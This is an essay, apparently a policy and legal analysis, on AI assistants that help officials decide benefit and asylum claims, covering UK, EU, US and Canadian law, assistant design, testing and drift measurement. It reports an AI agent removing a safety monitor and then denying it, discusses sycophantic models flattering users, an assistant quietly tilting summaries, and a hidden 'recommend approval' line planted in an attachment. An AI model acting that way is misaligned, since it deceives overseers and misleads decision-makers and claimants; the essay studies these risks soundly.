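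The Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018) that English law has no free-standing rule requiring officials to treat like cases alike. Protection against unequal treatment comes instead from specific duties. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits many kinds of discrimination, though several of its provisions do not apply to immigration. It also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

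The Court of Appeal applied that second duty to software in *Bridges* (2020), about police use of live facial recognition. The South Wales force had not satisfied itself that the program was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose how it had trained the program, but the court said commercial secrecy did not relieve the force of its own duty. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, reads the case as creating a continuing obligation to look for discriminatory effects. An agency would therefore need to check its assistant again after an update.

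Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had completed equality and data protection assessments for both tools before the pilots and intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both were in use. The barristers say that without a published assessment they cannot be satisfied that the department met its duty. That is fair, but an unpublished assessment is not necessarily inadequate.

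The opinion describes several serious legal risks. The claims about secrecy and monitoring look the strongest because they do not depend on proving what any one caseworker read. The opinion also argues that using the tools without adequate safeguards would probably breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a rigorous assessment before a state sends someone to a country where they may face torture.

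### When assistance counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and laws that contain safeguards. An agency may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision, because the article still applies if no person is really involved in the decision.

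In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan using a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that estimated how likely she was to repay her debts. The agency said that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency had not made the decision.

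An assistant that recommends granting or refusing a benefit could fall under this ruling if officials nearly always follow it. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether following seven recommendations in ten would be enough. An assistant that only summarises a case is less likely to fall under the ruling because it makes no prediction or recommendation, even though its summary may influence the official just as much.

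A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), concerned what people can learn about such a decision. An automated credit assessment had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. A public agency that uses a language model could show how different data would have affected a result by changing one fact in the file and running the model again, but only if it had kept the same model and prompt.

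The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general prohibition remains for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as a person's religion, political opinions or sexuality, and most asylum interviews contain some data of this kind.

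Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The act requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and lets ministers define that phrase further by regulation. As Sales pointed out in August 2025, UK courts had not yet interpreted the new provisions. They may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it. A caseworker who reads the evidence and sometimes disagrees with the assistant is surely meaningfully involved, and one who signs everything unread is not, but many real cases will lie between the two.

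Organisations may also misjudge how they make decisions. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* describes a study in which the UK's data regulator spoke to 30 employers about recruitment. The regulator concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Public agencies have different incentives, but they too tend to describe what officials are supposed to do rather than what they actually do.

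### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not depend on whether a decision is fully automated. It treats as high-risk AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override or stop them. The public body that uses a system has further duties:

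- It must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- It must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.
- It must generally tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them.

Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

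However, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "preparatory task" for an assessment, provided that it does not profile people. The act's introduction gives searching and text processing as examples. A vendor could argue that summarising an interview is also a preparatory task. The counterargument is that a summary can change what the official believes about the claim. Whether the exemption applies may depend on guidance and litigation.

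In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law lecturer Johari explains in an article on asylum. Public bodies may have even longer for older systems, since the act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030. Johari argues that governments using AI on asylum claims must still comply with refugee law in the meantime, including the ban on returning people to danger. That is right, but a general duty is harder to enforce than a specific requirement to test a system and keep its logs.

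Johari also criticises the act for letting states exempt asylum from a rule that two people must separately verify a system's output. But that rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, so even without the exemption it would not require a second person to check a summary.

### The United States and Canada

In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects people who are legally entitled to a benefit. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk that the procedure will produce an error along with the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Federal law also requires states to offer people like Kowal a fair hearing if they are denied unemployment benefits. An assistant that often left out evidence would raise the risk of error, but a state could answer that claimants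 have a chance to correct errors at the hearing.

Courts have applied due process to decisions made with faulty software. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool Idaho used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was too unreliable to satisfy due process. In *Cahoo* (2019), a federal appeals court let people whom Michigan's system had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud pursue their claims against state officials. In both cases the software largely determined the result, so neither settles what due process requires when an adjudicator uses an assistant and then makes the decision.

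Courts can also set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", and many states have similar rules. Under *State Farm* (1983), an agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The test resembles the English duty to weigh relevant considerations. Under *Chenery*, courts apply it to the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a denial with fluent reasons would be harder to overturn than one with thin reasons, as in the Canadian visa cases.

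The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum for federal agencies, M-25-21, applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, continuing monitoring, trained human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. An agency could avoid the rules by maintaining that a summary is never a principal basis for a decision. The memorandum also does not bind the states, which decide claims like Kowal's.

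Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making reaches further, because it covers technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement. Departments must complete an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels. At the top two, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions to the people concerned and monitor results, and the requirements become stricter as the level rises. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply. A department could not avoid the directive just by showing that an official signed each decision, but it could argue that a particular tool does not assist the official's judgement.

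### Whether requiring a human protects anyone

Many of these rules rely on an official to supervise the software. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, challenged that approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

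Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and find it hard to tell the two apart. The policies therefore make matters worse, in Green's view, because they let a government adopt a faulty tool on the promise that somebody will catch its mistakes, and then shift the blame to the official who missed one. Green wants agencies to show beforehand that a tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case for the tool.

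The Home Office's answers illustrate the second step. The department has said that one reason it doesn't tell claimants about the tool is that caseworkers must read the transcript. Norris also cited a "human in the loop" principle, saying that the tools' design prevents caseworkers from using them alone to decide a claim. Neither answer contains evidence that caseworkers catch the tools' mistakes.

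One reply to Green is that people sometimes supervise software better than the argument suggests. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault that had made a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, display wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Like the Douglas County teams, they had other information about the families, which suggests that oversight can work when the official knows something the software does not. The finding is less reassuring for a caseworker who knows the case mainly through the software's summary.

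Another reply is that officials do more than catch errors. Sales argues that they can listen to a claimant, recognise the claimant's experience and make an exception that no designer foresaw. These are good reasons to keep an official in the process even if that person is bad at spotting the software's errors, but they do not show that the official's presence makes an unreliable tool safe.

Critics could also say that Green's alternative has the same weakness. An agency can write an impact assessment as a formality and hold a consultation that few people notice, then use both to legitimise the tool. The proposal's strength is that it requires evidence. The Home Office could produce that evidence by giving caseworkers summaries with known omissions and counting how many of the omissions they notice. The EU's AI Act already combines human oversight with testing and monitoring, but it does not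 clearly require anyone to run that experiment.

### Why most of these tests miss a pattern

Suppose an assistant leads an office to deny six more claims in every 100, all borderline. In each case the adjudicator read the file, considered the evidence, gave adequate reasons and reached a result that a reasonable adjudicator could reach. Each of the six claimants could go to court and lose, although none would have been denied before the office began using the assistant.

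| Test | What the court mainly examines | Whether it could expose the six extra denials |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and fettering | How the official made this decision | No, unless a common instruction caused them |
| Relevant considerations and mistakes of fact | The evidence in this file | No |
| Fair procedure | What this claimant could know and answer | Only indirectly, if disclosure reveals a shared fault |
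| Enquiry into the tool | What the agency checked before and after adopting it | Possibly, if proper checks would have found them |
| English equality duty | Whether the agency looked for discriminatory effects | Only if they fall more heavily on a protected group |
| US due process | The risk of error and the value of safeguards | Possibly, if someone can show that the denials are errors |

*Mathews* comes closest to a test of the whole system, because courts applying it consider the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But the test concerns wrong results, and a borderline denial may not be wrong. The English duties of enquiry and equality also apply beyond the individual case, but they govern how an agency investigates rather than what it must achieve. An agency that carefully measured the shift and decided to accept it might satisfy both duties.

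Sales acknowledges that English administrative law is built mainly around individual justice, and that the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining cases that involve the same algorithm together. Judges could use test cases or group claims, but they are wary of going further. In *A* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a general test of whether a system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because the test would draw courts into statistical exercises they are poorly equipped to do. Claimants must also normally start a case within three months. A gradual change may take longer than that to appear in the figures, which is one reason Sales wants judges to extend the limit more readily for automated systems.

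Sales also suggests that, when there are signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the agency to explain how its system works and what results it produces. This makes sense because the agency holds the records. But the claimant must first find those signs, and a person with a single refusal letter has almost no way to do so and may not even know that the office uses an assistant.

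## How an assistant used by officials should behave

Individual claimants can rarely expose a faulty assistant, so much depends on what the agency requires of it before officials start using it. Administrative law offers a model for these requirements. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that courts often cannot judge whether an expert agency reached the right result, but can check that it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Caputo is writing about using AI to regulate AI, but adjudicators have a similar problem with an assistant. They cannot see how it arrived at a summary, so they need it to work in a way that they, and later a reviewer, can check.

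### Two responses to the same request

Suppose Kowal's adjudicator has skimmed the file and types, "Looks like she quit over weekends. Draft the denial." An assistant could return this:

> Ms Kowal left her job because she was unhappy with weekend shifts. Her employer met its staffing requirements, and she never reported a safety concern. State law requires claimants to complain before they quit. She did not have good cause, and her claim is denied.

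This is quick and readable, and its mistakes all favour the adjudicator's guess. It presents the hint as a finding. It repeats the employer's statement that Kowal never raised a concern, which her text message contradicts. It also turns a line of guidance into law and drops the exception for futile complaints. A better assistant might answer:

> I have not written a draft yet because your notes contain no finding on her main reason for leaving or on whether she tried to fix the problem. On her claim form, she gives three reasons: weekends, the commute, and night staffing, including two lifts without help (claim form, p. 2). The employer says she left after a quarrel about weekends and never raised a safety concern (reply, p. 1). She texted a supervisor that she "can't keep doing nights alone" (messages, p. 1). The rosters often show one aide on duty (rosters, pp. 1–8), which is allowed under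 state staffing rules. Hazardous conditions are good cause under the statute. Under the manual, which is guidance, claimants should seek a remedy first unless that would be futile. Neither specifies whether one text message is enough, so that is your decision. Nobody has asked either party about the lifts or how the supervisor replied, and the rosters cover only her last two months.

The longer answer takes the adjudicator several minutes and delays the letter they asked for. In an office with a backlog, some adjudicators would stop using an assistant like this. But the adjudicator can still deny the claim, and they get the letter as soon as they record their grounds.

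### What the official needs to see

Links to the exact source line help both the official and someone reviewing the decision a year later, but they take work to build and don't suit every sentence. If the assistant concludes from several documents that the care home was often short-staffed, no single line supports that, so it should label the conclusion as an inference and list the evidence for it.

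The assistant should also set out the evidence for each possible result and show what it left out. It can do the latter by listing every document and marking those it did not use or could not read, since a list of every omitted fact would be almost as long as the file. Ordinary software can produce the document list more reliably than a language model. The main drawback is false balance. If all the evidence supports Kowal, an assistant that must always find something on the other side will make a strong claim look doubtful, so it must be able to report that it found nothing.

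Labels that separate law from guidance keep an adjudicator from mistaking a manual for a statute, but somebody has to keep the labels current. They also should not imply that guidance is optional, because in some legal systems officials must follow published guidance unless they have a good reason not to.

Where the law leaves a choice open, the assistant should say so and leave it open. But it may not recognise where those choices arise. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families involved for too long. The researchers used language tools, including Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out from casenotes whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The tools could signal progress and gaps, but they failed to detect cases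 whose course depended on judgements grounded in social work training, which is where staff would have wanted help. The researchers needed models that could run locally, and a stronger model might do better. Still, a report that a family has met its goals could mislead a caseworker if the real concern was never among those goals.

If the assistant leaves a choice open, two adjudicators may decide it differently. The assistant could show how the office has decided similar claims and label this as past practice. That would help a new adjudicator, but over time the office might start to treat past practice as a rule.

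A statement of uncertainty is most useful when it is specific. An adjudicator who reads "The rosters cover only her last two months" knows what to ask for, but learns nothing about the claim from "this summary may contain errors." Users will also learn to skip the hedges if an assistant hedges every sentence.

### Drafting what the official decided

Because the reasons must be the official's own, the assistant should draft them only from grounds the official has recorded. If the adjudicator's notes contain only "quit over weekends", the letter should contain only that, and the assistant should warn the adjudicator in a separate note that the reasons don't address the text message. Some letters will be thin, but a reviewer will be able to see that something is missing. A hurried adjudicator may respond to the warning by adding "I have considered the text message" without considering it. If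 the office keeps the warning and the edit that followed, it can at least see how often this happens.

An assistant must never invent a ground for a decision, a quotation or a piece of evidence, even on request. This rule prevents almost no legitimate work. The one common exception is fictional files for training staff, which should be clearly marked as fictional.

The assistant's account of the evidence should also stay the same whatever outcome the official seems to want. The assistant can still argue one side on request if it labels the text as one-sided. For example, an adjudicator who is inclined to grant a claim may sensibly ask for the best case against granting it. But a passing hint about the adjudicator's preference should not change a summary that the adjudicator takes to be neutral.

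### Hidden instructions and concerns

A manager can change decisions by adding a line to the prompt, such as the earlier instruction to treat undocumented safety complaints with caution. An adjudicator who doesn't know about the line cannot correct for it or explain it to a court. The adjudicator's screen should therefore show every instruction that could affect the outcome. It is safer to have ordinary software copy these from the configuration than to ask the model to list them, because models often leave out what influenced their answers. Agencies have good reasons to hide some instructions from the public, such as checks for forged documents, but those reasons do not apply to the official who decides the claim.

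An assistant may also see something that looks seriously wrong, such as an order to record a phone call that nobody made. It should tell the official, decline to write the false record, and send a report to a person the agency has named to receive such reports. It should not contact the police, a journalist or the claimant on its own, because it sees only part of the situation and a mistaken report could expose private information or ruin someone's career.

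Even an authorised reporting channel can fail if it produces too many false alarms. Suppose five of an office's 10,000 claims a month involve real misconduct. An assistant that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send about 104 reports, about 100 of them false. Whoever receives them will probably stop reading them. The agency needs either a very low false-alarm rate or a channel limited to a few clear kinds of misconduct. Staff should also know what the assistant reports. If they feel watched, some will turn to outside chatbots.

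### Testing for these behaviours

An agency can test each behaviour on copies of closed files before any claimant is affected.

| Behaviour | Test |
|---|---|
| Links every statement to its source | Experts open a random sample of links and count the statements that the passages really support. |
| Shows both sides and what it left out | Testers add one decisive document to a file and check whether it appears in the account. |
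| Separates law, guidance and inference | Testers ask questions that only the guidance answers, and check the label. |
| Leaves open choices open | Testers mix settled questions with ones that experts agree the law leaves open. |
| States uncertainty | Testers remove a key fact and then restore it. The warning should appear and then disappear. |
| Drafts only from recorded grounds | Testers leave a necessary finding out of the official's notes and check that the draft does not supply it. |
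| Gives the same account whatever the hint | Testers run the same file with a hint to grant, a hint to deny and no hint. |
| Invents nothing | Testers ask for a denial that the file cannot support, then trace every fact and citation. |
| Discloses instructions that affect outcomes | Testers add an instruction that disfavours some claims and check that the official's screen shows it. |
| Reports concerns through the authorised channel | Testers stage an order to falsify a record and check who receives the report. |

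A perfect result on a small test proves less than it seems to. If testers add a decisive document to n files and the assistant misses none of them, they can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate p is below the value given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

If the assistant misses nothing in 100 test files, its true miss rate could still be nearly 3%, or almost 300 people in an office with 10,000 claims. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the agency would need about 600 files without a miss. These figures assume that the test files resemble real ones. If the planted documents are easier to spot than those in real files, the test will understate the miss rate.

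### Evidence on sycophancy

The poor response to Kowal's file is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user against the evidence. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Okumura cites research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to rate answers that matched their expectations above accurate ones.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, partly on accounts of personal conflicts, and found that the models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated those answers higher, so an agency that chooses an assistant by staff preference may choose the most sycophantic one.

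An assistant can become less cautious even when the user doesn't ask for flattery. When the practical prompts in Okumura's experiment asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one answer in 200 remained cautious about causes. An official who asks an assistant to draft the reasons for a denial is also asking for a rationale. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on benefit or asylum files, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

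Okumura suggests using one system to make proposals and another to audit them. In a benefits office, a second model could check the first model's draft against the file without seeing the adjudicator's hint. This removes one source of bias, but two similar models may still miss the same fact.

To measure the effect of hints on its own assistant, an agency has to allow for the fact that models vary between runs anyway:

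effect of the hint = share of files that change with opposite hints − share that change with identical prompts

Suppose an assistant's list of important facts changes in 44 of 200 files (22%) when testers switch the hint from "grant" to "deny", and in 14 of 200 (7%) when they run the same prompt twice. The hint then accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. An assistant with a result like that should not summarise evidence for an official who is already leaning towards a decision.

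### What developers and buyers specify

OpenAI's published Model Spec, the current version of which dates from 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of the behaviours above follow from these. OpenAI's model, which the document now calls GPT, should be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. It should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

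The exception for explicit requests matters in a public office because the request can come from the developer who builds the assistant. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that a user may not know that a developer has overridden the model's objectivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but it only encourages outside developers to follow the same principles. A vendor that broke no law or usage policy could therefore build an assistant that quietly leans towards denial, so an agency that wants disclosure has to require it in the contract.

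Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution is also stricter about honesty in one respect. Claude may keep a company's instructions confidential, but it should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, and it should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it doesn't say why. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a developer could explicitly instruct a model to mislead users about which model it was. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company said some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a government buyer should ask which kind it is getting.

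OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and Anthropic wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now because its judgement isn't good enough. Mowshowitz reports that the current Model Spec also tells GPT to flag disagreements and any sign that somebody has compromised human oversight. An agency still has to create a channel for such reports and name someone to read them.

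An executive order of July 2025 set out two "unbiased AI principles" for the models that American federal agencies buy. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, how to write these principles into contracts. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, developers must not build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

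That last condition comes close to a duty to disclose instructions, but it covers only ideological ones, and an instruction about undocumented safety complaints would probably not qualify. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a cautious vendor might hesitate to correct a gap like the one Rickman found between summaries of men's and women's care needs, even though correcting it would make the summaries more accurate. The principles don't require evidence on both sides of a case or reasons drawn from the official's notes, and they don't bind the states that decide claims like Kowal's.

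A specification also does not guarantee behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of the sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which behaved in a way that OpenAI's own rules prohibited. In later tests by OpenAI, its GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, out of 100, for compliance with the Model Spec. The tests used a small set of chosen scenarios, many of them hard, so the scores do not show how often everyday answers break the rules. OpenAI admits that its models still do not fully reflect the current version of the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that, a week before releasing that version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

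### Obedience and refusal

When somebody with authority gives an assistant an instruction that looks wrong, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that the assistant should obey within set limits. On this view, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that a model should pursue on its own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a vast scale.

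The argument is even stronger in a benefits office, where a legislature has already decided who gets to make which choice. An assistant that treats the good-cause rule as too harsh and tilts its summaries towards claimants takes discretion that nobody gave it, and does so in every adjudicator's cases at once. Voters cannot remove it, and courts cannot ask it to explain. Resistance by people is not always admirable either. The Boston housing staff Lipsky described, for example, were resisting an order to integrate.

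The opposing argument is that officials have prevented abuses by refusing to cooperate. In September 1972 President Nixon's White House counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of several hundred supporters and staff of Nixon's election opponent and wanted them investigated. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Anyone who wants to abuse a large agency normally needs many officials to cooperate. If software can select the taxpayers and draft the letters, far fewer people have to agree.

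*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, warns of "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to whoever directs them and indifferent to the law. It proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to take illegal actions and obey at least the core of constitutional and criminal law. Anthropic goes further in its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with them even at Anthropic's request.

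Supporters of obedience can accept most of the law-following proposal, because an order to break the law is not a lawful instruction. The main disagreement is about lawful orders that seem abusive. A dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, when the US Defense Department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about a contract rather than a model's own choices, but the arguments are the same. One side objects that a private company should not overrule an elected government on what the law permits. The other replies that legislators wrote much of the law before such uses were possible, so the law may permit things they would have banned.

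The law-following proposal is difficult to apply because somebody must decide what is illegal. Falsifying a record clearly is, but it is often unclear until a court rules whether an office has fettered its discretion or a denial is unreasonable. If an assistant refused every instruction it judged unlawful in such unclear cases, it would be deciding legal questions for the agency, and its mistakes would delay payments to people who need them.

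It therefore makes sense for the assistant's response to depend on how clearly illegal an instruction is. If a manager tells the assistant to invent a call to Kowal's employer, it should refuse. If the manager tells it to recommend denial for every care aide who quits, the order is probably unlawful, so the assistant should stop making those recommendations, explain why and report the order. If the agency openly requires written evidence of safety complaints, the assistant should apply the rule, even if it is harsh, and show the adjudicator where the statute allows exceptions. In each case it should act openly, because an assistant that quietly produces a weaker draft when it disagrees would be much harder to hold to account than one that refuses.

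An assistant's refusal to write a letter may achieve little while officials can still write it themselves. Refusals will matter more as agencies let software do more of the work and employ fewer people who could do it instead.

### What the assistant owes the claimant

Kowal, the claimant, does not give the assistant instructions and should not be able to. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, text inside a document has no authority over the model, which stops people from winning claims by hiding "recommend approval" in an attachment. If the assistant finds such a line, it should ignore the instruction and show it to the adjudicator. It should not treat the line as proof of dishonesty, since an adviser may have added it without the claimant's knowledge.

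Kowal's interests still count. Newsroom America reports that "care" in the current Model Spec includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it does not work for, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing them. The negotiation example fits a benefits claim only loosely, because the adjudicator is not Kowal's opponent. The adjudicator has a duty to find out what happened, including facts that help Kowal, so an assistant that serves the adjudicator properly has to look for those facts too, though it doesn't need to become her advocate. If a state's courts interpret unemployment law generously towards claimants, the assistant should report that as part of the law, without adding any generosity or suspicion of its own.

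The assistant should keep Kowal's own words on any disputed point, including her hesitations, and mark what other people said about her as their account. It should also tell the adjudicator which questions only Kowal can answer. Caputo notes that people affected by a decision often have local knowledge that an agency lacks, and Kowal is the only person in the file who was there when she lifted the residents. If the adjudicator decides not to ask her, the assistant should not write to her without the adjudicator's knowledge. It can record in the file that nobody asked about the lifts, and a judge would see that record if Kowal appealed.

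## Measuring whether decisions have drifted

A court that reviews Kowal's claim sees one file, so it cannot detect that an office has begun to deny six more borderline claims in every 100. An auditor who reads 100 files may also miss the change if each decision is reasonable. Two samples of 100 often differ by six denials through chance alone, so an office that wants to detect drift has to compare denial counts in much larger samples. It can do this only if it kept the right records at the time.

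### What the office has to record

| Record | What it helps the office find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and source documents, with dates | Whether decisions moved after somebody changed the assistant |
| The assistant's full output | What the official saw before deciding |
| The official's edits | Whether officials correct the assistant less often than they used to |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether officials still read the originals |
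| Type of claim, the official, and how the office assigned the case | Whether two groups of cases are comparable |
| Outcome | Whether the pattern of decisions has moved |
| Any appeal and its result | Whether reviewers overturn more decisions |

The office needs the same record for cases handled without the assistant, so that it can compare the two groups. Software should do the recording. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues took drafting times and edits directly from the screen the adjudicators worked on, whereas the Home Office's pilots depended on what caseworkers wrote down.

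A log that records questions but not answers can be of little use. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office keeps every question caseworkers put to its policy search tool. But the same question may get a different answer after an update to the model or the country notes, so unless the department also stores the answers, nobody can check later what a caseworker read.

Records of how cases end are often missing too. Tuckett found that since the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it had been unable to tell its decision-making units what happened to their decisions on appeal. In 2023 inspectors also asked the department to routinely collect data on claimants' vulnerability and protected characteristics, such as disability, but by November 2025 it had not done so. Without that data, the department could not tell whether a new tool had changed outcomes for disabled claimants.

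The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to keep logs for at least six months, but an office that wants to compare this spring's decisions with last spring's needs more than a year of them. Keeping logs longer puts more sensitive information at risk, and staff may reasonably fear that managers will use the timings in them to set targets. An office can reduce both problems by limiting who may see individual records and giving managers only totals.

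### Rerunning the same files

Reference cases are a fixed set of test files with agreed good answers, which an office reruns whenever the assistant changes. Experts might choose 200 closed files, including some rare ones such as complaints about unsafe work. For each file, they agree on the facts a summary must contain and the rule that applies. Before a new model or prompt goes live, the office runs the old and new versions on all 200 files and compares the results.

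Suppose the old version fails on 20 files and the new one on 30. Between two separate samples, a difference this size could easily be chance, but both versions were tested on the same files, so the office can look at the ones whose result changed. Suppose 14 got worse and 4 got better. If the update made no real difference, each of these 18 files would be as likely to get better as worse, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The office has good reason to hold the update back and read the 14 files.

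Because the files stay the same, a change in the mix of claims cannot explain the result. But the test covers only the assistant, so it would not detect adjudicators who had begun to accept suggestions they used to question. To catch that, the office could slip some reference cases into officials' ordinary work each month, though this would take some of their time. Reference sets also lose value if the people who write the prompt can see them, since they may fix how the assistant handles those 200 files and nothing else. It helps to hide the set from them and add recent cases each year, while leaving a core unchanged for comparison.

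Many files, like Kowal's, have no agreed right answer, but the office can record the disagreement. If seven out of ten experienced adjudicators would grant her claim and the assistant suggests denial in nine runs out of ten, it favors an outcome most of them would reject. If last month's version suggested denial in only four out of ten, the assistant's suggestions have changed. Drift is a change that nobody chose, so an office can detect it without first settling which decision is right.

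Reviewers can also judge which of two outputs is better without agreeing on a standard. Magesh and colleagues used such comparisons partly to avoid defining a good set of questions, and they cite research that found ranking more reliable than scoring where quality depends on people's values. But a ranking doesn't show whether both outputs are bad.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Paired files, like those Rickman made by changing the gender in care records, can show whether the assistant treats some people differently. For Kowal's claim, testers might write two versions of her statement with identical facts, one in fluent English and the other with the grammar of a recent learner. If the assistant's summaries of the second version leave out the two lifts more often, and the difference is larger than the variation between identical runs, the language caused it.

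An office can make as many pairs as it likes, which is useful for groups too small to study through real decisions. It can also show the two versions to different officials, chosen at random, and see whether their decisions differ. Showing both to the same person would reveal that it was a test.

A paired test can detect only the effects of differences that testers thought to create. Real claimants from one language group may also use the same interpreters or describe dates in a similar way, and a test that varies only the grammar will miss any effects of these similarities. The test also does not show how many real claimants a difference affects.

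### Marking a random sample

To find out how often the assistant fails in live use, experts can check a random sample of its work against the original record. The Home Office's specialists failed 45 of the 203 interview summaries they checked after the launch, or 22%. If p is the share that failed and n the number checked, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For the Home Office this gives 0.222 ± 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 / 203), or 22% plus or minus about 6 points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 28%. Counting only the 30 summaries that also failed the second review, the range is about 10% to 20%. The department would have to check about 740 summaries to cut the 6-point margin to 3. The margin here depends much more on the number of summaries checked than on their share of the total. A random sample of 203 from 70,000 summaries is almost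 as informative as 203 from 7,000, so the criticism that the department checked just 0.3% is weaker than it sounds.

The interval describes the tool's overall failure rate only if the department picked the 203 at random, which it has not confirmed.

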